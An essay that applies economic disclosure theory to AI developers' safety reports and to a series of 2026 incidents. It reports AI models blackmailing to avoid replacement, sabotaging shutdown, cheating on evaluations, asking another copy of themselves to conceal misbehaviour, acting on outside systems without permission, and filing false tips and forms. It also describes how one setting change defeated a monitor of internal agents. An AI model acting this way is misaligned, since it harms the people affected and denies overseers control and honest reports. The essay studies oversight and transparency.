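METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI had also told METR of internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found the overt misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

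That argument is reasonable, but it makes good results hard to interpret. A fall in observed misconduct could mean a model has improved or has become better at hiding its misconduct. Evaluators can look for other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning and its behaviour in ordinary work. METR credited OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR also said ordinary testing before release could not establish whether a model had learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

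Economists have studied monitoring and testing for decades, but mostly of people or firms. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes applying that work to AI, using game theory to examine whether a set of tests supports a claim of safety. It warns that evaluating AI may differ enough from other kinds of evaluation to need its own theory.

### What outside evaluators could check in 2026

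Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it tasks and reading its answers through an interface. They do not see the systems in which the developer uses it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard for evaluators to judge the risks of a developer's own use of its models. Those risks depend on which permissions the models have and how well the developer monitors them.

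METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than an ordinary customer. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

METR said that it and OpenAI understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and that the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

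A right to block publication recreates the selection problem. If developers used it to stop unfavourable reports, the public would see only favourable ones, even if the evaluators were honest. METR's report is some evidence that OpenAI did not use the right this way in this case, since the report disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a report with worse findings.

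METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also worked inside the two companies in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems monitoring Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). METR found that changing a single setting would cause the company to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator working through an interface would probably have missed it.

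In July and August, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could question OpenAI about how it had compiled the data it gave them, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

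The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Very different arrangements could fulfill these promises. Charnock and colleagues list four options for publishing the findings: publish nothing, state only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. The public would learn almost nothing from the second option, since a developer could issue the same statement whether the review was good or bad.

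They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether anything removed was material to the conclusions. They also mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication to reduce its legal and reputational risk. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit, because a developer could commission several reviews and withdraw from those that went badly.

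### What partial verification can do

The unraveling argument still applies to whatever part of a developer's claims outsiders can check. Suppose that buyers of the five models can verify whether a grade is at least 3 but cannot verify the exact grade. The developers with grades 3, 4 and 5 all prove that their models reach grade 3, and buyers pay them $40, the average value of the three models. Buyers infer that a silent developer's model has a grade of 1 or 2, so they pay $15 for it. The grade 5 developer still cannot show that its model is better than the grade 3 model, but buyers can now separate the three safer models from the other two, which they could not do when they had no way to verify any claims.

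Tiered access gives the public the main results and lets vetted reviewers also see material too sensitive to publish. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which tested how eight AI systems responded to known jailbreaks. They published the overall results but reserved the exact prompts, templates and code for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Navaie proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for safety research that also aims to allow checks without releasing hazardous or confidential details.

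Reviewers who work inside a company can sometimes see more with less security risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that these reviewers can use the company's own computers in a secure room, whereas remote access may require the developer to send credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them.

Tiered access can help the public even though the public never sees the evidence. In the earlier example, a reviewer with access to the developer's records could confirm that the published pass came from the only test the developer ran. That one-sentence confirmation would restore the value of the pass from about 1.1 to 1 to its original 4.5 to 1.

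A reviewer does not have to check every result to deter lying. Suppose a developer can gain $1 million by falsifying one of ten results, and a reviewer picks one result at random to check. The chance of catching the lie is 10%, so lying does not pay if getting caught would cost the developer more than $10 million in fines and lost business. If the reviewer checks three results, a loss of more than $3.3 million is enough.

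These benefits depend on the reviewer's honesty, because few people can check the reviewer's statement. A reviewer who needs the developer's permission to return next year has a reason to be lenient. A legal requirement for audits would remove that reason only if the developer could not choose a more lenient auditor. Readers can at least find out who paid for a review, whether the developer could block the report, and whether the reviewer saw a complete list of the tests. The list matters because a reviewer who reran only the published tests could confirm every figure and still not know what the developer had left out.

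## Estimating what disclosure costs the developer

A developer that could prove its model is safe may stay silent because disclosure would cost more than it brought in. A disclosure cost is whatever a firm loses by disclosing, apart from any change in how good people think its product is. For example, a developer bears this cost when a rival copies a safeguard described in its report. Customers lost because the report shows the model is unsafe are not part of it, since the unraveling argument already includes their reaction to the news.

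Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who face a cost of disclosure. Verrecchia (1983) studied managers who face such a cost when deciding whether to release news about their company's value. Both found that firms disclose only if their quality is above a certain level, called the disclosure threshold.

### The disclosure threshold

Suppose many developers each sell one model, with safety grades spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay $1 per point of expected grade, and proving a grade costs $10. If everyone is silent, buyers pay $50, so developers with grades above 60 gain by disclosing. The remaining grades then average 30, so developers above 40 disclose too. The cutoff falls to 30, then 25, then 22.5, and settles at 20. Silent models then sell for $10, and a developer with a grade of 20 would also earn $10 by disclosing, because it would sell at $20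 and pay $10 for proof.

In general, if disclosure costs c and the threshold is t, silent models have an average grade of t/2. The developer at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Developers that stay silent | Price of a silent model | Average spending on disclosure per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | lowest 10% | $5 | $4.50 |
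| $10 | lowest 20% | $10 | $8.00 |
| $25 | lowest 50% | $25 | $12.50 |
| $40 | lowest 80% | $40 | $8.00 |
| $50 | all | $50 | $0 |

If disclosing cost $50, even a developer with a perfect grade would be left with only $50, which it could also get by saying nothing.

Buyers can now infer from silence only that the grade is below the threshold. When disclosure costs $10, a silent developer may have a grade of 19. Buyers would pay $19 if they knew, but proving the grade would leave the developer with $9, so it stays silent and accepts $10. A reader who assumed the worst would wrongly put its grade at 0.

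Anyone interpreting a developer's silence therefore has to estimate what disclosure costs. Suppose buyers believe that disclosure costs $10 when it really costs $25. They pay $10 for a model with no disclosed grade, so only developers with grades of 35 or more disclose. The undisclosed grades average 17.5, so buyers undervalue those models by an average of $7.50.

The same cost deters more disclosure when developers differ less. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows that nobody discloses if the cost is at least as large as the gap between the best firm's value and the average. If grades ran only from 80 to 100, that gap would be $10, and nobody would disclose at a cost of $10. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it harms the firm more. A more accurate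 safety test could therefore lead to more disclosure even if publishing the result cost just as much.

### The costs an AI developer faces

Disclosure can help a developer's rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain research papers and required several approvals before publication. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the aim was to keep a competitive advantage. Safety reports can also reveal information that competitors could use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that figures on computing power could reveal a developer's research strategy, and that details of a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model is released.

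An embargo makes sense if the information loses its commercial value with time. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, notes that the threshold for disclosure falls as the cost of disclosure falls, so a firm that is silent today may disclose later. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind went beyond delaying papers and also blocked comparisons that put its Gemini models in a bad light, which is ordinary withholding of bad news. An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing cannot tell whether the company was protecting commercial value or hiding a bad result.

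Smith distinguishes good news that would lead rivals to expand, such as strong demand for a kind of product, from good news that would discourage them, such as a firm's own technical lead. Only the first kind costs the firm anything to disclose. A developer that explains how to build a safer model gives rivals something to copy, but if it only proves that its model is safer, it may take customers from them.

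Disclosure can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to publish its evaluations and risk classifications while "minimiz[ing] information hazards" and protecting commercially sensitive information. The reviewers wanted the developer to specify its redaction criteria in more detail and in advance, which would limit its discretion. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

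How much disclosure harms the developer depends on the subject. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or by the model. A general account of alignment practices rarely exposes a weakness, but a description of a particular monitor might show someone how to get past it, including the model itself if it is misaligned.

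Lawyers for an injured customer could use a developer's own test results to show that it knew of a danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that developers have reasons to suppress information if the law doesn't protect them from liability. There is little direct evidence that fear of liability has led an AI developer to withhold information, though a firm with that motive would be unlikely to announce it. Withholding information also carries legal risk. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in an American case that included its failure to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia.

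A developer that discloses information may also draw the attention of regulators and politicians. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company admitting that its internal models work with little human oversight. The call in Congress for oversight after the Axios article shows that this can happen, although that information came from insiders, not from a company's own report.

Staff time is probably the smallest of these costs for a large company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was 120 pages long. If 30 people who each cost the company $600,000 a year had spent two months on such a card, it would have cost $3 million. That amount could deter a small developer but would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company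 has to list those models and set up a procedure. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

The last cost is the precedent that disclosure sets, because readers who get a report with one model expect one with the next. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who found these lapses particularly disappointing because the companies had promised such reports. It would have been harder to criticize a company that had made no such promise.

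*Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb 2011) analyzes firms that try to make their silence less suspicious. Their audience is unsure whether they have anything to disclose, so a firm known for saying little attracts less suspicion when it is silent. To build that reputation, a firm may hide both good and bad news, or hide some good news and disclose some bad. Grubb applies the model to Google's choice not to give stock analysts quarterly earnings guidance. An AI developer with the same aim might leave out a favorable test result so that a later omission would not stand out.

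### Private costs and costs that society shares

In the example with a $10 cost, buyers pay developers an average of $50 whether or not anyone discloses. Developers spend an average of $8 each on disclosure, so as a group they would be better off if they could all commit to silence. If disclosure only changes who gets the money, that $8 per developer is also a loss to society.

Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is best for society, even when the information has wider uses, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He found no support for mandatory disclosure. He also warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

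The argument is strongest when the seller's cost uses up real resources, such as the time of engineers and auditors. Other costs can hurt the developer without being a loss to society. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in sales if it published a safeguard that rivals could copy, while the rivals and their customers would gain $15 million. The developer keeps the safeguard secret, although publishing it would leave people $5 million better off in total. That total could change if the disclosure sped up a race between developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors might accelerate their own research if they learned that a developer had shifted computing power to internal use.

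Compensation paid after a lawsuit is mostly a transfer from the developer to the people it harmed, although both sides' legal fees are a real expense. Regulatory attention may cost the developer money and still benefit the public if it leads to better safeguards. Losing a reputation for reticence harms almost no one but the developer, because outsiders gain when they can draw firmer conclusions from its silence.

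Misuse differs from the other costs of disclosure because most of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. If publishing an attack method would do $100 million of damage and the developer would bear only $5 million of it, the developer has too weak a reason to keep the method secret. The public could then want less disclosure than the developer would choose.

Tiered access and delayed publication reduce some of the costs. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose audits as a compromise between outside scrutiny and the protection of proprietary technology. Such arrangements keep information from rivals and attackers, but a regulator can still object to what it reads.

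Redaction rules can also separate disclosure costs from bad news. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which the developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

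### When outsiders do not know the cost

The threshold model has an awkward implication: no firm ever discloses anything below the threshold. In practice companies often announce bad news about themselves. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain this by letting the cost vary from firm to firm and assuming that only the firm knows its own. A firm with quality x and cost c discloses if

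x − c ≥ p

where p is the price of a silent firm. Buyers set p equal to the average quality of the firms that stay silent, as before.

Suppose that three quarters of the developers in the example can disclose for free and the rest face a cost of $40. The price of a silent model settles at $20. Developers who can disclose for free reveal any grade of 20 or more, while the others reveal only grades of 60 or more. The silent pool therefore contains equal numbers of the two groups. Their average grades are 10 and 30, so the overall average is 20.

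A developer with no disclosure cost will now publish a grade of 25, well below the market average of 50, while one with a high cost withholds a grade of 55. The average cost is still $10, but 30% of developers are silent instead of 20%, and their grades range from 0 to 60 instead of from 0 to 20. A reader who knows only the average cost would be too confident in estimating a silent developer's grade.

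A developer would publish the worst possible news only if its disclosure cost were negative, meaning that it loses something by staying silent. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this. If models without a published grade sold for $20, and a developer expected silence to cost it $30 in fines or lost trust, it would disclose any grade.

The estimates come from a model fitted to 19,060 observations of companies that could issue a forecast of the next year's earnings. They imply that a company had a 34% chance of issuing a forecast if its earnings later matched analysts' expectations. The chance was 42% if earnings were two standard deviations above expectations and 27% if they were two below. Good news made disclosure more likely, but many companies volunteered bad news. The estimated cost of disclosure varied so widely that it was negative about a third of the time.

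These figures do not transfer directly to AI. A company that hides a poor earnings forecast will have to report the earnings within about a year, whereas a developer might keep a bad safety result secret indefinitely. The estimates also assume that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the same data fit many different costs. "Cost" in this model covers anything that makes a firm more or less willing to disclose, so the estimate shows that some firms gain from publishing bad news, but not what they gain.

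Bertomeu and colleagues also found that every firm may disclose even when disclosure has a cost. In the original example, a developer just above the worst grade is close to the average of the developers below it, so even a small cost can keep it from disclosing. If very bad outcomes are common enough, every firm is far above the average of those below it. In one of their examples, this gap is never less than 1, so every firm discloses at any fixed cost smaller than 1. Buyers who feared a disastrous AI model might penalize silence in this way, provided that they would bear the harm themselves.

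### Why Anthropic published the blackmail test

The system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which Anthropic placed the model inside a fictional company and let it read emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, and it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported a considerable backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

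Anthropic may have disclosed the result to influence the rest of the industry and, through it, public policy. Before the launch, its product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on all the labs. This explanation fits what Anthropic did next. It ran a similar test on 16 models, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4. But Gerstenhaber could have said this whether or not it was true, and he was describing a general policy, not this result. Goldman also thought that the backlash could make other companies less open, which would defeat the purpose.

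Recruitment is another possible motive, because researchers want to publish their work. ITdaily reported that DeepMind's restrictions frustrated its scientists and that some left because of them. A company that lets its safety staff publish awkward findings may find it easier to hire and keep them. Recruitment could explain why Anthropic published the research, but not why it published on the day it began selling the model, since a paper several months later would have served the researchers' careers about as well.

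Anthropic may have been trying to earn a reputation for candour. Smith notes that managers can do this by disclosing bad news, and readers who have seen a company admit a failure have more reason to believe its reassurances. The backlash does not rule this out, since a company might accept a short-term loss to gain trust later. The follow-up research also fits this motive, but it could also fit a simpler one, limiting the damage. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, observed that Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models, as a company with that motive would.

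The company may also have feared that someone else would find the behaviour first. Within days of the launch, an outside group, Palisade Research, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. If publishing a bad result costs a developer $10 million in lost trust, but having outsiders discover it and allege a cover-up would cost $30 million, publishing is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above one in three. Fear of discovery explains the timing better than recruitment does, because outsiders could test Claude Opus 4 as soon as it went on sale. But the scenario that produced the behaviour was highly contrived, and outsiders might never have tried anything like it.

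Fear of outside testing cannot explain disclosures about models that outsiders cannot use. For example, OpenAI described the failures of its long-running model when only its own staff had used it. In such cases, a developer may disclose because it fears leaks by employees, or because it wants to influence policy or build trust.

A combination of reputation and fear of exposure best fits the evidence, though one case is not enough to be sure. Anthropic may also have underestimated how much attention the test would get. Under each of these explanations, the company expected publication to do it little harm, or even to benefit it overall.

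Readers who conclude that a developer's disclosure costs are low should judge its later silences more harshly. If buyers in the example knew that a silent developer had no disclosure cost, the unraveling argument would apply in full, and the developer would get $0 for its model. If they knew its cost was $40, it would get $40. Publishing bad news freely suggests that a developer's costs are low, so readers have less reason to excuse its silence later.

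## Estimating whether outsiders know that evidence exists

A silent developer may have nothing to report, perhaps because it has not finished a test or because nobody has read its records. If outsiders cannot tell such a developer from one that is hiding a bad result, unraveling stops early, even when proof is free and every buyer reasons correctly.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold news that rivals could not use, such as a forecast of annual earnings. Part of his answer was that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the same problem and found that firms disclose only some of what they know.

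### Hiding among those that know nothing

Suppose again that developers have safety grades spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay $1 per point of expected grade. Disclosure is now free, but only half the developers have evidence of their grade. The other half have none and cannot prove that they have none. The two halves have the same average grade.

If every developer is silent, buyers pay $50, so developers that can prove a grade above 50 do so. Out of every 100 developers, 75 then stay silent. Fifty of them have no evidence and an average grade of 50, and the other 25 have evidence and an average grade of 25. The price of a silent model drops to $41.67. Developers that can prove a grade between 42 and 50 now disclose too, but this lowers the price only to about $41.42, where it settles.

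In the original example, the price fell to the minimum because each departure lowered the average of the remaining pool. Here, the developers without evidence cannot leave, which keeps the average up. A developer that can prove its grade is 5 can therefore stay in the pool and receive $41.

To find the threshold in general, let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, let p be the chance that a developer has evidence, and let t be the threshold. The silent pool contains a share 1 − p with no evidence and average quality ½, and a share pt that is hiding a result and has average quality t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so t must equal the average quality of the pool:

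t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a developer has evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
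| 0.999 | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

A developer with a grade below 9 out of 100 can hide its evidence even when outsiders are 99% sure that the evidence exists. This threshold falls slowly as outsiders become more certain, because when the silent group is small, a few developers without evidence are enough to raise its average grade. Roughly halving the threshold requires cutting the chance that a developer has no evidence to a quarter, from 1% to 0.25%.

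Developers that really know nothing lose money because of this. Their average grade is 50 whatever p is, but they receive $24 when p is 0.9 and only $9 when it is 0.99.

Buyers in this model already give a silent firm the lowest value that any disclosure rule could justify, as Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) prove in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*. In the example with p = 0.5, a silent model would sell for $41.92 if informed developers disclosed every grade above 30, and for $42.50 if they disclosed only those above 60. The actual threshold gives the minimum, $41.42. A reader who treats silence as proof of the worst grade therefore undervalues most silent models.

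Smith shows that if quality in an industry follows a bell curve, the share of firms that disclose stays the same when the average or the spread changes, because the threshold for disclosing moves with them. So if one developer reports results more often than another, that does not show that its models are safer. It may have more evidence because it looks harder for it.

### Which evidence outsiders can assume exists

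Smith doubts that this model suits earnings forecasts, since a company almost certainly knows something useful about its own earnings. He thinks it suits drug companies better, because investors cannot predict when trial results will arrive. AI developers have some evidence that outsiders can assume exists and some that arrives at times outsiders cannot predict.

Outsiders can usually be confident that results of standard tests on a released model exist, just as they can be confident that a company has earnings figures. A large developer that sells a frontier model has almost certainly tested its ability to help with cyberattacks, particularly if its safety framework promises such a test. If the framework names ten tests and the system card reports nine, p for the missing result is close to 1. Google removed the doubt about some results for Gemini 3 Pro by describing the tests without publishing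 what they found. In such cases, a reader can draw a fairly harsh conclusion, after allowing for any downsides of publication.

Outsiders know much less about models that a developer uses only internally. Before OpenAI wrote about the failures of its long-running model, outsiders could not have inferred anything from the absence of a report, because they did not know there was anything to report on. The Axios article by Mills later raised p for unreleased models in general, so silence about them has been more suspicious since.

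Training runs are harder still, because a developer may save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and examine only a few closely. One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this checkpoint gained access to outside systems in January and that the company did not discover it until August. Anthropic therefore had a record of the event for about seven months without knowing what it contained.

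Unread logs are the best reason to take seriously the disclosure model's innocent developers, who stay silent because they have no evidence to disclose. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The company found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

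Outsiders cannot repeat that search, and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the ones under investigation. This illustrates the theory's central difficulty, which is that a developer with nothing to hide cannot easily prove it. A reviewer with access to the records could help by checking how the search worked and rerunning it on a sample.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI models acted on outside systems without permission. These incidents offer a rough test of the theory because outsiders had little idea beforehand how many such incidents developers knew about. All dates in the table are in 2026, and a dash means that no date or duty is given.

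| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who told the public, and when | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI reported its role on 21 July | Below California's threshold; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | After 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | No general US duty |
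| Meta's case | – | – | 5 August | US securities rules, if material to investors |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | Anthropic, 9 September | No general US duty |
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September | – |
| OpenAI's agents and US agency websites | Summer | – | OpenAI, by 25 September | No general US duty |
| Google's case | – | – | September, after a press report | US securities rules, if material to investors |
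| Anthropic's visa-form filings | May and August | Late September | The New York Times, then Anthropic, 9 October | No general US duty; the White House demanded disclosure the same day |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | The police and Anthropic, 9 October | As for the visa forms |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The year of the August visa filings is less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in 2025, but Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes filings "across May and August", which suggests a single summer.

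Few of these disclosures were clearly required by law. The broadcaster CNA, in an explainer published on 16 September, found no general American requirement for developers to report dangerous model behaviour when they discovered it. Listed companies had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors, and state laws covered breaches of personal data. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

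### Whether one disclosure drew out the next

Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, point out that after Citibank reported defaults on its loans to the Third World, other banks made similar announcements. They explain this with a model in which firms tend to receive evidence together. When one firm discloses, investors conclude that its rivals probably have evidence too, and become more suspicious of rivals that stay silent.

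Suppose evidence of incidents is equally likely to be common or rare. Each of two developers, A and B, has an 80% chance of holding some if it is common and a 20% chance if it is rare. Outsiders therefore start out thinking there is a 50% chance that B has evidence, which puts B's threshold at 41. Then A discloses, which is four times as likely if evidence is common, so outsiders raise their estimate for B to 68% and its threshold falls to 36. If B can prove that its grade is 38, it was better off staying silent before A disclosed, but now it is better off disclosing.

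The content of A's news could have a similar effect. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, firms' results are related but the times they receive them are not. If A's bad news convinced buyers that grades in the industry only ran up to 80, B's threshold would fall to 33, even though B's chance of having evidence had not changed. B would disclose to show that its own news was less bad than buyers feared. Good news about the industry slows disclosure. Disclosures cluster in this way only if firms could have spoken before the public news arrived. If the bad news comes first, it lowers firms' likely grades along with the threshold, so the share that disclose does not change.

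Both models fit the events of late July reasonably well. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar evaluations, so when OpenAI disclosed an intrusion, readers had good reason to suspect that Anthropic's records contained one too. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents nine days later. It also encouraged other AI labs to carry out similar reviews, and anyone could then ask a silent developer whether it had done so. Meta made its disclosure six days after Anthropic.

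*Herd behavior in voluntary disclosure decisions* finds the same pattern in other industries. A firm is more likely to publish a forecast of its capital spending when more of its industry has already done so. The study considers two possible reasons, that managers learn from the earlier disclosures or that they are protecting their reputation with investors, and either would produce much the same run of disclosures.

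### Whether the developers already knew

The economists' models assume that B already has its evidence and is choosing to withhold it. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, so on this account the company was looking for evidence it did not know it had. It then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

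Jung and Kwon suggest that if outsiders learn bad news and a manager then reveals that things are less bad than they feared, the manager may have been withholding that information all along. Willison described Anthropic's incidents as "similar (albeit less impressive)" to OpenAI's, which is the kind of news such a manager would release.

Two details favour Anthropic's explanation. It did not report the January incident with the other three in July, and it disclosed that incident six weeks later. A company that had known about all four would probably have published them together in July, when OpenAI was drawing most of the criticism, rather than make another admission in September. If it had held one back in the hope that nobody would find it, it would have had little reason to disclose it so soon afterwards.

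The order of the disclosures also fits a search for incidents better than a falling threshold for disclosure. The model predicts that worse and worse news will come out as p rises, but Anthropic's news became milder, from intrusions into organizations' systems to forms that its models should not have submitted. According to the company's October report, as quoted by PJ Media, its staff first looked for incidents as severe as those of the summer and then "broadened the search to lower-severity cases".

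The theory also implies that developers with the best news should disclose first. After 21 July, a developer that had searched its logs and found nothing would have gained most from saying so. Admissions are easier to find than reports of clean results, perhaps because such a developer could not prove that its search had found nothing.

So OpenAI's disclosure probably did prompt Anthropic's, mainly by giving Anthropic a reason to search. This differs from the mechanism in the economic models, but it still affects how outsiders should interpret a company's silence. Anthropic has since built a classifier that automatically detects and blocks an AI model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. If the classifier works as described, Anthropic will know about most future attempts when they happen, and it will have more difficulty saying that an incident went unnoticed in its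 logs.

The Medicare case could point the other way, depending on when OpenAI learned of the breach. The breach happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it in September, when OpenAI apologised, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). If OpenAI knew about it in June, it withheld the incident throughout the July controversy, as the threshold model would predict. If OpenAI found it in a later search, it could not have disclosed it before then.

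### Victims, journalists and politicians

Some of these incidents would have become public whatever the developer did. Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were likely responsible. OpenAI could still choose whether to admit its role, but investigators were already looking for the attacker. Google's case became public after a press report, so it is weak evidence of Google's willingness to volunteer bad news.

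Outside researchers added to the pressure on developers to disclose. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a simple, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents thought to be linked to OpenAI. A developer that expects outsiders to find evidence of such incidents has less to gain from silence, even if nobody has raised their estimate of what it knows.

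By contrast, the recipients of the visa forms and the false police tip do not seem to have known that an AI model was responsible until Anthropic told them. The tip had gone into a spam filter. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, in a statement, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

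Anthropic did not discover the tip for the first 72 days of that delay, so only the nine days between discovering it and telling the police can count as withholding. Once the company had told the police and the State Department, it could no longer keep the incidents secret, since either could speak to the press. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* notes that The New York Times was first to report the visa applications. The private notification was therefore the voluntary step, and the public report followed when publicity was already likely. However, Anthropic had told the police that it planned to publish a report, so it may have intended to publish anyway.

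Political pressure also rose. American lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since July, and in early October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that oversees AI development and safety. On 9 October the group declared that notifying those affected and repairing the harm were "not optional". PJ Media notes, however, that it named no penalty for failing to report.

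That demand came two days after Anthropic notified the police, so it cannot have caused the notification, though the company may have anticipated it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a scandal over something it had hidden. Such pressure explains the October disclosures better than those of July, when the Force did not exist and Anthropic reported its intrusions within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

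### Incidents still missing from the table

The table contains only incidents that somebody disclosed, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of incidents developers disclose. Nine disclosures could come from nine incidents or from ninety. A rise in disclosures could mean that developers had become more open, were searching harder, or had models that misbehaved more often.

Incidents that affect other people's systems are also more likely to appear in the table, because they leave traces outside the company. If a model switched off a monitor inside its developer's network, there might be no outside witness. American agencies recognised this in guidance published in October. As Hoefer explains, the guidance counts some failures of control as incidents even if they affect nobody outside the developer, but following it is voluntary.

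The column showing when developers learned of each incident relies mostly on the developers' own statements. A company that had known for months could give a later date, and only an employee or a reviewer with access to its records could contradict it.

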